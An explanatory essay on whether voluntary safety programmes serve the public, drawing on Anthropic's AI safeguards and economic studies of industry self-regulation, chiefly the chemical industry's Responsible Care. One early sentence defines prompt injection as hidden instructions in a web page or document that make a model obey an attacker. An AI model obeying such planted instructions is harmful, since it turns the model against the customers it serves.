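# When AI safety measures adopted for commercial reasons also serve the public

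## What does it mean for a company's safety measure to serve the public?

Companies often join or adopt sets of safety standards that no law requires, known as voluntary programmes. For example, a chemical manufacturer may sign its trade association's code of conduct, or an AI company may publish a policy on how it will test its models for dangerous abilities. Most companies that adopt these programmes expect something in return, such as more sales or less attention from regulators. Since the 1990s, economists, political scientists and management scholars have tried to find out whether anyone else benefits.

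Two safeguards at Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, show the difficulty. The first protects paying customers, the businesses that build on Claude. They worry about data leaks and about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document so that the model obeys them. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) reported that Salesforce's customers in finance and health care pushed Salesforce towards Anthropic because they thought its model was more secure than competitors' models. A bank that wants this protection can pay Anthropic for it.

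The other safeguard protects potential victims of biological weapons, who may never use Claude. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in 2026, it diverted almost every question about biology to a weaker model, because its tests indicated that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing such a weapon. Paying users bore the inconvenience, and Anthropic wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had expected legitimate users to find the filter frustrating. It later retrained the filter, which cut the diversions by about 85% in its own tests, but it still diverted questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design. The safeguard also benefited Anthropic commercially, because the crude filter let it sell the model for other purposes weeks or months earlier than if it had waited for a finer one.

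### Why companies pay for safety

Economists call a harm an externality when it falls on people outside the transaction and the company does not pay for it. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, gives the example of a factory that pollutes a river and bears none of the losses to fisheries downstream. Lenox doubts that altruism will prevent such harms for long, since shareholders can remove altruistic managers and rivals can undercut their companies' prices. More often, Lenox argues, outsiders shift part of the cost back onto the company through the threat of regulation, boycotts, lawsuits, or trouble hiring and keeping good staff.

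AI companies face versions of all of these. Customers reward security, as the Salesforce case suggests. Liability gives a company reason to prevent accidents that could end in court or exceed its insurance. Reputation matters because a chatbot that produces hate speech under a client's brand embarrasses both firms. Safety can also attract recruits and investors. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's published safety policy and its chief executive's warnings about AI appealed to engineers, safety researchers, investors and business buyers. Finally, a company may adopt measures voluntarily in the hope of delaying, weakening or preventing a stricter law. Joint pledges by AI companies invite that suspicion whenever legislators are considering binding rules.

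The same pressures can also work against safety. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and then had to warn prospective shareholders that the resulting dispute could harm its reputation and drive away customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the same prospectus as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an interviewer that the company's safety work makes commercial pressure harder to bear.

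A measure adopted for selfish reasons can still do good. A factory that mends a leaking pipe to save solvent protects the river as well as one that mends it out of conscience. Motive is still a clue to what the company would have done anyway. A firm that saves money by cutting waste has reason to cut it with or without a voluntary programme, whereas a firm trying to head off a law may stop once the threat has passed. Asking firms about their motives is little help because, as Harrison points out in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*, a firm that wants to avoid regulation has an interest in persuading officials that the market gives it enough reason to behave well.

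### The additional effect

A safety measure serves the public when it reduces harm to people outside the company by more than would have happened without it, and when this additional effect exceeds the harm its side effects cause.

A safety measure's side effects also matter, because they can be larger than its direct benefit. The biology filter slowed honest researchers along with dangerous users. A less visible side effect is that a measure can keep a law from passing. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016), a review of voluntary environmental programmes, describes the worry that such programmes make a problem seem under control and so reduce the pressure on politicians to act. A pledge that cuts a harm by a tenth but delays a law that would have halved it leaves the public worse off, even if every company keeps its word.

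How large a programme's benefit appears depends on the baseline. Harrison distinguishes three. The easiest is emissions in a reference year. A harder one is business as usual, meaning what would have happened without the programme. The hardest is the regulation that might have come instead.

The apparent effect of the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme depends on what its results are compared with. In 1991 the agency asked companies to cut their releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by the end of 1992 and by 50% by the end of 1995. By 1995 the total had fallen by 55%, and many people called the programme a success. But more than a quarter of the fall came before the programme began, and between 1990 and 1995 companies that never joined cut their discharges by 36%, compared with 55% for participants. The participants' extra cuts came to 11%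 of all 1990 releases and transfers. Harrison puts the programme's contribution lower still, partly because two of the chemicals were already subject to an international treaty on the ozone layer, and partly because the companies that signed up may have been those already planning to cut.

### How researchers estimate it

That last problem is self-selection. Companies that join a programme already differ from those that do not, so simply comparing the two groups is misleading. Suppose, for example, that ten of twenty chatbot companies sign a safety code, and a laboratory asks every chatbot the same 1,000 risky questions before and after the signing and counts the harmful answers.

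| Average harmful answers per 1,000 | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 50 | 20 | −30 |
| Non-signatories | 80 | 60 | −20 |

The gap of 40 in the "after" column overstates the code's effect, because a gap of 30 existed before anyone signed. The signatories' improvement of 30 also overstates it, since the other companies improved by 20 without signing, perhaps because better training methods had spread through the industry. A before-and-after comparison with a control group subtracts the other companies' improvement from the signatories', which gives an effect of 10.

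Even that answer depends on the assumption that the signatories would also have improved by 20 without the code. If they had instead improved by a quarter, the same proportion as the others, they would have reached 37.5, and the code's effect would be 17.5. Researchers look at trends from before the programme to judge which assumption is more believable.

Matching deals with the differences between the groups more directly. The researcher pairs each signatory with a non-signatory of similar size, business and past record, and leaves out companies that have no close match. But researchers can only match companies on recorded traits, and few databases record managers' support for joining a programme or how far an organisation's identity depends on environmental excellence. In a study that Coglianese and Nash describe, members of one US environmental programme stood out for these two traits.

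Researchers can get around such hidden differences with an instrumental variable, something that makes companies more likely to join but affects the outcome only through joining. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) used regulatory pressure over pollution as the instrumental variable to study Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code on safety and pollution. They argue that this pressure makes a company more likely to join but does not itself change the number of accidents at a plant. Suppose that similar pressure raises the share of companies signing the invented chatbot code from 30% to 70%, and that companies under pressure average 4 fewer harmful answers than the others. The pressure led 40 in every hundred companies to sign, so the effect of signing is 4 divided by 0.4, or 10 fewer harmful answers.

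*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, uses Dow Chemical as an example. Local pressure on a plant in New Jersey may bring the whole company into Responsible Care, including a plant in Louisiana that faced no such pressure. The reasoning depends on the New Jersey pressure affecting pollution in Louisiana only through Responsible Care. It fails if cleaner technology developed in New Jersey also makes it cheaper to clean up in Louisiana.

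A researcher can't know in advance which way self-selection will bias the result. Comparing companies that join a programme with those that don't will overstate its effect if the joiners would have improved anyway, and understate it if they joined because they find improvement difficult and want to learn from others. Laws sometimes allow a cleaner test. *Are management-based regulations effective?* covers about 31,000 US manufacturing plants. Because 14 states required pollution planning in the 1990s, the study can compare plants by their state's rules instead of by their owners' choices.

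None of these methods can correct for bad data. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) used emissions reports that US law requires, because earlier work had found that companies slant the reductions they report voluntarily. Often there is no data to analyse. Harrison cites a European Commission study of 137 voluntary agreements, 118 of which did not require companies to report their monitoring results.

### Why a measure may achieve nothing

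A standard may have no effect because of symbolic compliance, in which a company adopts the standard's outward form but not the conduct it is meant to bring about. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, note that this can come from "conscious deception or naivete". They also describe membership as a possible "smoke screen", because it makes careful and careless firms look alike to outsiders.

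A company can also do everything it promised and still protect nobody. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, a review of research on organisations, distinguishes gaps between policy and practice from gaps between means and ends, and argues that the second kind is now the more common and consequential of the two. An AI company has the first kind of gap if it announces tests for dangerous abilities and quietly skips them. An auditor with access to its records would find out. If the company instead runs every test on schedule, but the tests are too weak to detect those abilities, it has the second kind of gap and would pass the audit because its records are in order.

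Whether a standard serves the public therefore depends heavily on what it requires. An input standard sets the procedures a company must have, such as a risk assessment before each release, while an outcome standard sets the results it must reach, such as a limit on how often a model gives usable instructions for a weapon. Responsible Care set input standards. King and Lenox observe that a company could meet its requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes" by using less paper in its offices. Outside reviews do not solve this problem if the reviewers check only inputs. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, describes reviewers who confirmed that a chemical company had a written plan for transport accidents but did not assess whether the plan would work.

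Input standards persist because procedures are easier to inspect than results, and because companies like the freedom these standards leave them. Outcome standards also have a weakness, because someone must choose the right outcome. Harrison reports that Canadian factories cut the weight of their registered on-site releases by 30% between 1993 and 1998, but the toxicity-weighted total of those releases rose by 9%.

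Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that these disclosures describe effort rather than results.

### From chemicals to AI

Three kinds of AI measure now raise these questions. Frontier safety frameworks are companies' published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards follow. In joint pledges, several companies make the same promises. Content Credentials attach signed information about how a media file was made. All three are largely input standards, and hardly anyone has estimated their additional effect.

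Older industries can supply some of the missing evidence, because researchers have studied their voluntary programmes for decades, often using emissions data that companies had to disclose by law. Nash finds that industry codes tend to appear where the public distrusts an industry and a few large firms dominate it, a description that also fits the leading AI companies fairly well.

The analogy is weakest on the number of companies and the pace of change. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger could compare 2,735 chemical plants over 14 years. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and if all of them adopt similar frameworks at about the same time, there is no control group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention this obstacle in other concentrated industries. AI safeguards also change faster than anyone can study them. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's original biology filter within months,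 so a careful evaluation of the first version would have described something no longer in use.

Rare and very large harms pose a more serious difficulty. Researchers can count the pollutants that chemical plants release every year, but an AI-assisted biological attack might happen once or never, so several years without one would be weak evidence that a filter works. The commercial motive to prevent such harms is also weaker. Lawsuits and insurance premiums can push a company to prevent damage it can afford to pay for, but Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Victims would bear any losses beyond the company's own assets and the insurance it could buy.

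## When does a company gain by protecting other people?

A company pays the whole cost of its safety work but usually keeps only part of the benefit. How much it keeps depends on the private share of harm, which is the fraction of the harm it causes that it bears itself, through lawsuits, lost customers or damage to its own property. An invented example shows how much safety work self-interest motivates at different shares, and what a voluntary programme can add.

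### The private share of harm

Suppose a company can put any amount of effort, s, into safety. Each unit of effort prevents harm worth 10, of which 3 would have fallen on the company and 7 on other people. The total cost is s²/2, so each unit costs more than the last, as happens when a company fixes its easiest problems first.

The company's own gain is 3s − s²/2. The company adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it saves, which happens at s = 3, where its gain is 9 − 4.5 = 4.5. Society's gain includes the harm avoided by everyone, so it is 10s − s²/2. This is highest at s = 10, where it equals 100 − 50 = 50. At the company's choice of s = 3, society gains 30 − 4.5 = 25.5. A company that bears 30% of the harm and considers only its own gain therefore delivers 51% of the maximum gain to society.

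If a unit of effort prevents harm worth h and the company's private share of that benefit is a, the company chooses effort s = ah. Society then gains ah² − a²h²/2, which is a fraction a(2 − a) of the possible h²/2.

| Private share of harm | Share of the attainable gain that self-interest delivers |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 30% | 51% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 70% | 91% |
| 90% | 99% |

A selfish company does more than the private share alone would suggest, because the first units of effort cost the least and it still has reason to pay for them. Outside pressure achieves most when the private share is low. In the table, raising that share from 10% to 30% adds 32 percentage points, while raising it from 70% to 90% adds only 8.

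The rule is less reassuring when safety requires a large upfront investment. Suppose the company must first build a testing laboratory for 5. Its private gain of 4.5 doesn't cover that, so it makes no effort, although the best choice would have gained society 45 after paying for the laboratory. A private share can also be too large. If bad publicity costs a company 15 for every 10 of actual harm, it overspends on safety and society gets 75% of the attainable gain. If bad publicity costs it 20 for every 10 of harm, the overspending uses up the whole gain.

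The company in the example would make an effort of 3 without joining a voluntary programme, so a programme that requires an effort of 3 adds nothing, however much good that effort does. A programme can achieve more only if something rewards the company for going beyond 3 or penalises it for stopping there.

### Heading off a law

A law is one such penalty. Suppose legislators are considering a law that would require an effort of 6, but they would drop it if the company voluntarily pledged an effort of 4.

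| | Effort | Company's gain | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own choice | 3 | 4.5 | 25.5 |
| Voluntary pledge | 4 | 4 | 32 |
| Law | 6 | 0 | 42 |

If the law would pass with probability p without the pledge, a company that waits gets 4.5 × (1 − p) on average, because it gets nothing if the law passes. The pledge gives it 4 for certain. A risk-neutral company, which cares only about the average outcome, volunteers when 4 is more than 4.5 × (1 − p), which is true when p is above one ninth, or about 11%.

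If the company waits, the public can expect 25.5 + 16.5p, where p is the chance that the law passes. The pledge gives the public 32, so the public gains from it only if p is below 6.5/16.5, or about 39%. Between 11% and 39%, both the company and the public benefit. Above 39%, the company still wants to make the pledge, but the public would be better off refusing it. At 80%, for example, the public would expect 38.7 without the pledge, so the pledge leaves it 6.7 worse off.

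The public loses in that case because it accepted too small a pledge. The company faced an 80% chance of the law and would have pledged up to 5.7 to avoid it. A pledge of that size would have given society a gain of 40.7, more than it could expect from waiting. The public's outcome therefore depends largely on whether the people who could demand a law hold out for a good offer.

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) argues that when companies restrain themselves voluntarily to forestall a law, the public can benefit as well as the companies, once the cost of political influence is counted. In its model, consumers have to bear a cost to enter politics. While a monopolist normally deters a rival by making entry unprofitable, these companies keep consumers out of politics by making them better off, until a law would add too little to justify a campaign.

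Suppose, in the same invented example, that campaigners who care about society's total gain can spend 10 to give the law an 80% chance, and that it has no chance without them. If the company makes no pledge, the campaign is worth 13.2 on average, more than it costs, so they go ahead and society ends up with 28.7 after the expense. If the company pledges 4, the law would add only a further 10, or 8 on average. That is less than the campaign costs, so they don't campaign and society keeps 32. The same pledge left society 6.7 worse off when the law had its chance without anyone spending on a campaign, but here it leaves society 3.3 better off. The public is protected because the campaigners can still go ahead if the pledge is too weak.

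Maxwell and colleagues show that companies cut their toxic releases when the threat of regulation grew, which they measured by membership of conservation groups. This supports the claim that companies respond to political pressure. It is weaker evidence that the public gains, because we cannot tell from the data what a law would have achieved. Conservation-minded neighbours and customers may also have pressed companies directly, even where no law was likely.

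The optimistic argument also requires people to judge pledges accurately. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, reports experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Relatively modest voluntary programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking stricter rules, most strongly when every company in an industry took part. Some of these people may have reasonably decided that the remaining problem was not worth pursuing. But if modest programmes are enough to dissuade people from seeking stricter rules, companies have little reason to offer more.

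Officials respond to pledges too. In an early model, from *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997), a regulator and a polluter negotiate a deal under the threat of legislation. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) adds an earlier stage in which the company can cut pollution on its own. The regulator then tries to negotiate an agreement and turns to the legislature only if the talks fail. The regulator can raise the chance that a law passes by working harder on its case, but this takes resources.

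Early self-restraint makes the regulator less willing to do that work, because a law would then add less. In the invented example, the pledge reduces what the law would add from 16.5 to 10. Fleckinger and Glachant find that society still gains from self-restraint if legislation is the regulator's only tool. If the regulator would settle for an agreement, society loses, because the company has weakened the threat of a law, which the regulator could have used to get a better agreement. They also point out that Lyon and Maxwell reached the opposite result in 2003 with a model in which the regulator offers an agreement, with a subsidy, only after a law has failed. Because the order of events can reverse the answer, theory cannot settle whether forestalling a law helps the public. Settling it requires evidence about how likely the law was and what it would have required.

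Companies can also lobby to shape the law. De Bettignies and Robinson model firms that profit when socially responsible employees correct a social ill. In some settings, it pays such firms to lobby for bad rules and then profit from behaving better than those rules require. Corporate responsibility can then raise or lower social welfare, depending on how much it costs to capture the political process.

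### Taking the credit without doing the work

So far we have assumed that the company keeps its promises. It may be tempted to comply only symbolically when outsiders reward membership of a programme but cannot easily see what members do. Suppose a programme's label is worth 6 to a company in extra sales and goodwill. Real compliance costs 5, which leaves an honest member with 1. Pretending costs 1, mostly for paperwork, but a pretender loses 12 if someone exposes it. If the chance of exposure is q, pretending earns 5 − 12q on average, which is more than honest compliance earns when q is below one third.

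The value of the label doesn't affect this choice, because honest members and pretenders both receive it. A more prestigious label attracts more members without making them more honest. Pretending saves 4, so the loss from exposure must exceed 4 to deter anyone, even if discovery is certain. An established company with a famous name can easily lose that much, but a company with no reputation may not have that much to lose.

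If the label is worth only 3, an honest company would lose 2 by joining, so it stays out. A pretender makes 2 − 12q, where q is the chance of exposure, so it still joins if q is below one sixth, and the programme's members are then all pretenders.

A label can lose value when customers can't tell honest members from those who only pretend to comply. If customers would pay 6 for an honest member's label and nothing for a pretender's, and half the members pretend, customers have reason to pay only 3. The honest members then leave. This is adverse selection, in which a programme attracts the worst performers because membership hides their record. Once customers realise who remains, the label earns members less than pretending costs them, so a programme of pretenders survives only while outsiders are slow to find out.

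Companies with bad records may value membership more than others do. Lenox compares membership to insurance, because a company in court can cite its adherence to an industry code as evidence that it took reasonable care. This protection is worth more to companies that expect more lawsuits. Lenox adds that it can also make members less careful after they join, which economists call moral hazard.

A company can mislead the public with true statements. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) defines the term as disclosing good news about a company's environmental or social record while withholding some of the bad, so as to create too favourable an image. One of its examples is the cruise line Royal Caribbean, which promoted its advanced wastewater treatment when only 3 of its 26 ships had it. Those ships sailed in Alaska, where the law set the industry's strictest standards. Another example is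 a group of electric utilities that joined a US government programme for reporting greenhouse gases. The programme let them report successful projects and leave out the company total, so they reported reductions between 1995 and 2003 even though their actual emissions rose. Utilities that stayed out cut their emissions over the same period.

In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a company has two activities, each of which turns out well or badly for the environment. The manager may or may not know the results, and can withhold but not falsify them. Suppose the manager knows of one success and one failure. Reporting only the success is greenwash, and it prompts an activist to investigate. The activist may find the failure and run a campaign that costs the company money.

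Whether the company greenwashes depends on the expected penalty, which is the chance that a campaign works multiplied by what it would then cost the company. The company always greenwashes if the expected penalty is zero, and never does once it is at least as large as the difference in value between a success and a failure. If a success is worth 10 more than a failure, for instance, a one-in-four chance of a campaign costing the company 40 is enough to prevent greenwashing.

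At penalties between these extremes, what a company discloses depends on its reputation. Investors already expect failures from a company with a poor reputation, so it gains a lot by announcing a success, loses little by admitting a failure, and reports both. A company with an excellent reputation gains little from one more success and would lose a lot by admitting a failure, so it says nothing. A company with a middling reputation greenwashes.

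Greater scrutiny always reduces greenwash, but it also leads some companies to go quiet about their successes. Fewer do so when managers know more about their company's results. If the penalty is high enough to end greenwash altogether and managers have an even chance of knowing each result, companies whose activities turn out well more than two thirds of the time stay silent. If managers know 90% of results, only companies with a success rate above 91% stay silent, because investors then take silence as a sign of bad news. Lyon and Maxwell see this as a new reason for governments to encourage environmental management systems, which companies use to measure and manage their environmental effects.

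Some evidence fits the model. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, the major oil companies on average doubled the space their annual reports gave to environmental matters, according to research by Patten that Lyon and Maxwell cite. But writing more about the environment does not make tankers safer. The model treats the company's conduct as fixed and explains what the public hears about a harm, which affects the harm only if someone acts on the news.

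### A brand that outsiders lack

A well-designed voluntary programme rewards companies for honest effort. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) explains how, using the economic theory of clubs, which goes back to a 1965 article by James Buchanan. A club good is something that many people can enjoy at once but whose owner can exclude those who don't pay, such as a golf course or a toll road. A voluntary programme's good name is a club good because one member can advertise its membership without preventing others from doing the same, and companies outside the programme cannot use the name.

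Members earn the use of the programme's name mainly by meeting its requirements, and membership fees are a minor burden by comparison. Meeting those requirements gives the public cleaner air or safer products. Potoski and Prakash see the programme as a remedy for missing information, because some customers, investors and regulators would reward a responsible company if they could identify one. A company's own promise is poor evidence because the company can quietly change its policy. A programme's rules are harder to change, and outsiders need to learn about only one programme instead of each company's policy.

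In the first example, a club would raise the company's private return on effort. Suppose outsiders reward each unit of verified effort with 2. The company then gets 5 per unit instead of 3, chooses an effort of 5, and society's gain rises from 25.5 to 37.5. The reward itself is a transfer, so it does not change society's total. The club's additional effect is therefore 12, measured against what the company would do for private reasons alone. Potoski and Prakash use the same baseline in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* to study ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management.

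Regulators, as well as consumers, can reward a company for protecting other people. Only one of the three plant managers whom Potoski and Prakash interviewed described ISO 14001 certification as a signal to consumers, but all nine environmental regulators they spoke to recognised it as a sign of some commitment. The US Environmental Protection Agency promised no special treatment to members of its 33/50 programme. Yet Potoski and Prakash cite research by Innes and Sam which found that inspection rates fell by 6.6% for participants and rose by 8% for other companies.

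A club's sponsor has to decide how strict its standards should be. Strict standards achieve more per member and give the club a better reputation, but fewer companies find them worth the cost. Suppose that 100 companies would join a lax club that prevents 2 units of harm per member, 50 would join a moderate club that prevents 6, and 15 would join a strict one that prevents 10. The moderate club would prevent the most harm, 300 units in total, compared with 200 for the lax club and 150 for the strict one. More members also make the club better known, but membership no longer distinguishes a company once every company has joined. Some programmes ease the trade-off between strictness and membership by offering tiers. LEED, a certification programme for buildings, has four, from Certified to Platinum.

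In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash (2008) found that US Environmental Protection Agency programmes with more demanding entry requirements had fewer members, even though they offered larger rewards. To join 33/50, a manager only had to write a short letter promising to reduce releases of at least one listed chemical by any amount. The agency sent every company the same certificate and did not check whether it kept its promise. About 1,300 companies joined. Performance Track offered members fewer routine inspections and less paperwork but screened them more carefully, and after eight years it had about 550 members. Project XL offered the largest rewards, had the most demanding entry requirements, and attracted roughly one twenty-fifth as many members as 33/50.

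Programmes that offered larger rewards had fewer members, and Coglianese and Nash explain this by politics. An agency that favours companies it is supposed to police risks a scandal, so it screens applicants harder as the rewards grow. They conclude that government clubs can have many members or high standards but not both. Their comparison cannot fully separate the effect of strict screening from other differences between the programmes, such as how actively the agency recruited. It invited about 8,000 companies to join 33/50.

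The best compromise depends on who runs the club. *Green Clubs* (Van 't Veld and Kotchen, 2010) uses a formal model to compare three sponsors: an industry association that looks after its members' profits, an environmental group that looks after the environment, and a government that weighs everyone's interests. If a government cannot control how many companies join, it may do better to leave the club to industry when the public benefits are small, and to environmentalists when they are large. This implies that an industry-run code is not suspect in itself, but it also suggests that industry is the wrong sponsor where the harm to outsiders is greatest.

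Strict rules are not enough if nobody enforces them. Potoski and Prakash list three means of enforcement, which they call "swords": outside audits, publication of the findings, and sanctions. In the label example, these make exposure more likely or more damaging. But a sponsor can also weaken its own standard after the programme has earned a good name, since reputations take time to change. Some sponsors therefore limit their own power to change their standards. The body behind ISO 14001 changes a standard only with the approval of two thirds of the members who helped to develop it and three quarters of all members voting.

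### A reputation that nobody can leave

Companies in the same industry also share a reputation without choosing to. News of contaminated spinach hurt sales of every brand of salad. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* describes an industry's reputation as a commons, like a fishery that any boat can damage. The paper builds on the economist Jean Tirole's theory of collective reputation, which starts from the fact that outsiders observe individual conduct imperfectly. When people cannot tell a careful company from a careless one, they judge both by the group's record, and a newcomer may suffer for what others did before it arrived.

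Some of the damage shows up in share prices. Barnett and King cite a study by Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) in which a drug recall at one pharmaceutical company lowered the value of a portfolio of 50 rivals by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more value than the company making the recall. Barnett and King measured similar spillovers from accidents at chemical plants.

Such spillovers give companies a joint reason to be careful, but also give each one a reason to leave the work to others. In the first example, each unit of effort spares other people 7 in harm. If 2 of that 7 would have fallen on the company's rivals, each company would gain 12.5 if they all made an effort of 5, but only 10.5 if they all made their selfish choice of 3.

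| Gain to one company | Rivals make an effort of 3 | Rivals make an effort of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| It makes an effort of 3 | 10.5 | 14.5 |
| It makes an effort of 5 | 8.5 | 12.5 |

Each company gains 2 more by choosing 3, whatever its rivals do. This is free riding, which a club usually prevents by excluding outsiders from its benefits. A programme can stop outsiders from using its logo, but it can't stop them from benefiting when the public thinks better of the whole industry. Trade associations therefore sometimes make participation a condition of membership, as the American Chemistry Council did with Responsible Care. A company can still leave the association, and Lenox notes that antitrust law rules out many of the punishments companies might otherwise impose on one another.

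A joint effort can survive free riding. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) models an industry that will face an emissions tax unless it meets a joint target, and finds that a subgroup of companies still has reason to take part. In a simplified case, ten companies each face a tax of 5, which they can avoid through work that costs 20 in total. If five of them share the work, each pays 4 and the other five pay nothing. None of the five wants to quit, because the remaining four would have to pay 5 each, as much as the tax, and would have no reason to continue. The quitter would then have to pay the tax. In practice, the volunteers tend to be the large firms with the most to lose, while smaller firms can ride free without endangering the effort.

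A shared name can even improve conduct. *The Economics of Collective Brands* (Fishman, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2011) studies brands that producers share, such as the names of regions. A small producer may sell too little for customers to learn its record, so it has no reputation worth protecting. Under a shared name, customers see more of the group's past quality, which can give each member more reason to maintain it. But each member is also tempted to free ride on the others, and either effect can be larger.

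An industry can also repair its reputation without preventing any harm, which is more worrying for the public. Barnett and King point out that companies can act together to lobby, advertise and reassure people as well as to improve their conduct. Even honest reassurance has this effect. If people already know that chemical plants sometimes leak, they learn little from the next leak and punish the industry less for it. The companies then bear a smaller private share of the harm, and by the a(2 − a) rule they have less reason to prevent it.

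A programme might instead protect its members by setting them apart from the rest of the industry. Barnett and King list three requirements for this. Joining must be too expensive for poor performers but not for good ones. A credible judge, usually an outside auditor, must confirm that members comply. Outsiders must also be able to reward or punish companies individually.

### What the evidence can test

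If a programme asks only for what companies would do anyway, its members should improve no faster than similar companies outside it. They should improve faster if membership brings a reward they could not otherwise get or a penalty they would not otherwise face. Prakash and Potoski, in *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, predict that a programme will succeed when outsiders value what it requires and it enforces its rules. The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* adds pressure from campaigners or the threat of a law to these conditions.

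The label example implies that programmes without outside checks should attract companies with worse records than the companies that stay out. When such a programme brings in independent auditors, its worst members should improve or leave. If neither happens, the audits are probably too weak to expose anyone.

Where companies act to forestall a law, their efforts should grow as the law becomes more likely and fade once the danger has passed.

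Accidents can show whether an industry's joint safety programme has protected the public or only the industry's reputation. If the programme changes how companies behave, accidents should become rarer or less severe. If it only reassures people, accidents should remain as common as before, but an accident at one company should do less damage to its rivals' share prices.

The private-share model also predicts that members of a programme will reduce the harms that outsiders can observe and trace to a particular company, but do much less about equally serious harms that nobody can trace.

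## Did Responsible Care make chemical plants cleaner and safer?

Researchers have tested several of these predictions on the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. They had unusually good data, because US factories have had to report their yearly releases of listed toxic chemicals to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory, since 1987, and employers must report serious accidents at work to the federal workplace safety agency. The results matter beyond the US chemical industry, since Responsible Care has spread to 60 countries and a national commission recommended it as a model for oil and gas drilling after BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, note that nobody had at that point shown that Responsible Care, or any other self-regulation programme, reduced accidents.

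### How the programme began

On 3 December 1984 a toxic gas, methyl isocyanate, leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed an estimated 3,000 to 20,000 people. Another leak followed at the company's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia. Barnett and King quote an insurance broker who said Bhopal had given underwriters an excuse to refuse cover, even for chemical operations that posed no hazard to the public.

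The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, while the share with an unfavourable opinion rose from 40% to 58%. According to the industry's own polls, cited by King and Lenox, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. A careful company could therefore do little by itself to win back the public's trust.

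The companies acted through their trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council). It adopted Responsible Care in 1988, and its members ratified the programme in October 1989. The stated aim was to improve members' environmental and safety performance and thereby the public's opinion of them. Every member had to take part.

The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with local communities, pollution prevention, process safety, employees' health and safety, distribution, and the handling of products by suppliers and customers. All six were input standards that let each company choose its own targets.

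Each company also assessed its own progress once a year, had its chief executive sign the result, and sent it to the association. The association wrote that companies should "move at the pace that's right for them", as long as they reported continued progress. Its policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the code, but it had not expelled any by the time King and Lenox published their study in 2000.

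The association relied on embarrassment for any enforcement. It held thousands of meetings and forums a year, and at quarterly regional gatherings the chief executives of leading companies pressed laggards to improve. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox thought the meetings might spread good practice and shame the worst companies into improving, or that companies might instead relax once membership had eased the pressure on them.

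### Emissions

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies took part in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

Some chemicals are far more harmful than others, so the study weighted each one by the size of spill that triggers emergency action under US law. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. King and Lenox then compared each plant's weighted emissions with the amount expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

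Members were dirtier than similar companies outside the programme. They were also larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad name. This fits the idea that companies with poor records value membership more, although members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left.

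The study used two statistical models to test whether members improved faster, and they produced different results. An invented example with three companies shows how this can happen.

| Company | Membership | Yearly cut in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| A | Member throughout | 2% |
| B | Never a member | 4% |
| C | Joins halfway through | 3% before joining, 3% after |

One kind of model compares all the years when companies were members with all the years when they were not. Here the average cut is 2.3% in member years and 3.7% in the others, so membership looks harmful. A fixed-effects model compares each company only with itself. Companies A and B never change status, so they provide no evidence about the effect of joining. Company C improved at the same rate before and after it joined, so the estimated effect is zero.

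King and Lenox's results followed this pattern. In the first model, which also controlled for size, earlier emissions and other recorded traits, members improved more slowly than non-members. In the fixed-effects model, the difference was not statistically significant. King and Lenox therefore warned against concluding that the programme did harm, but were more confident that it had not helped.

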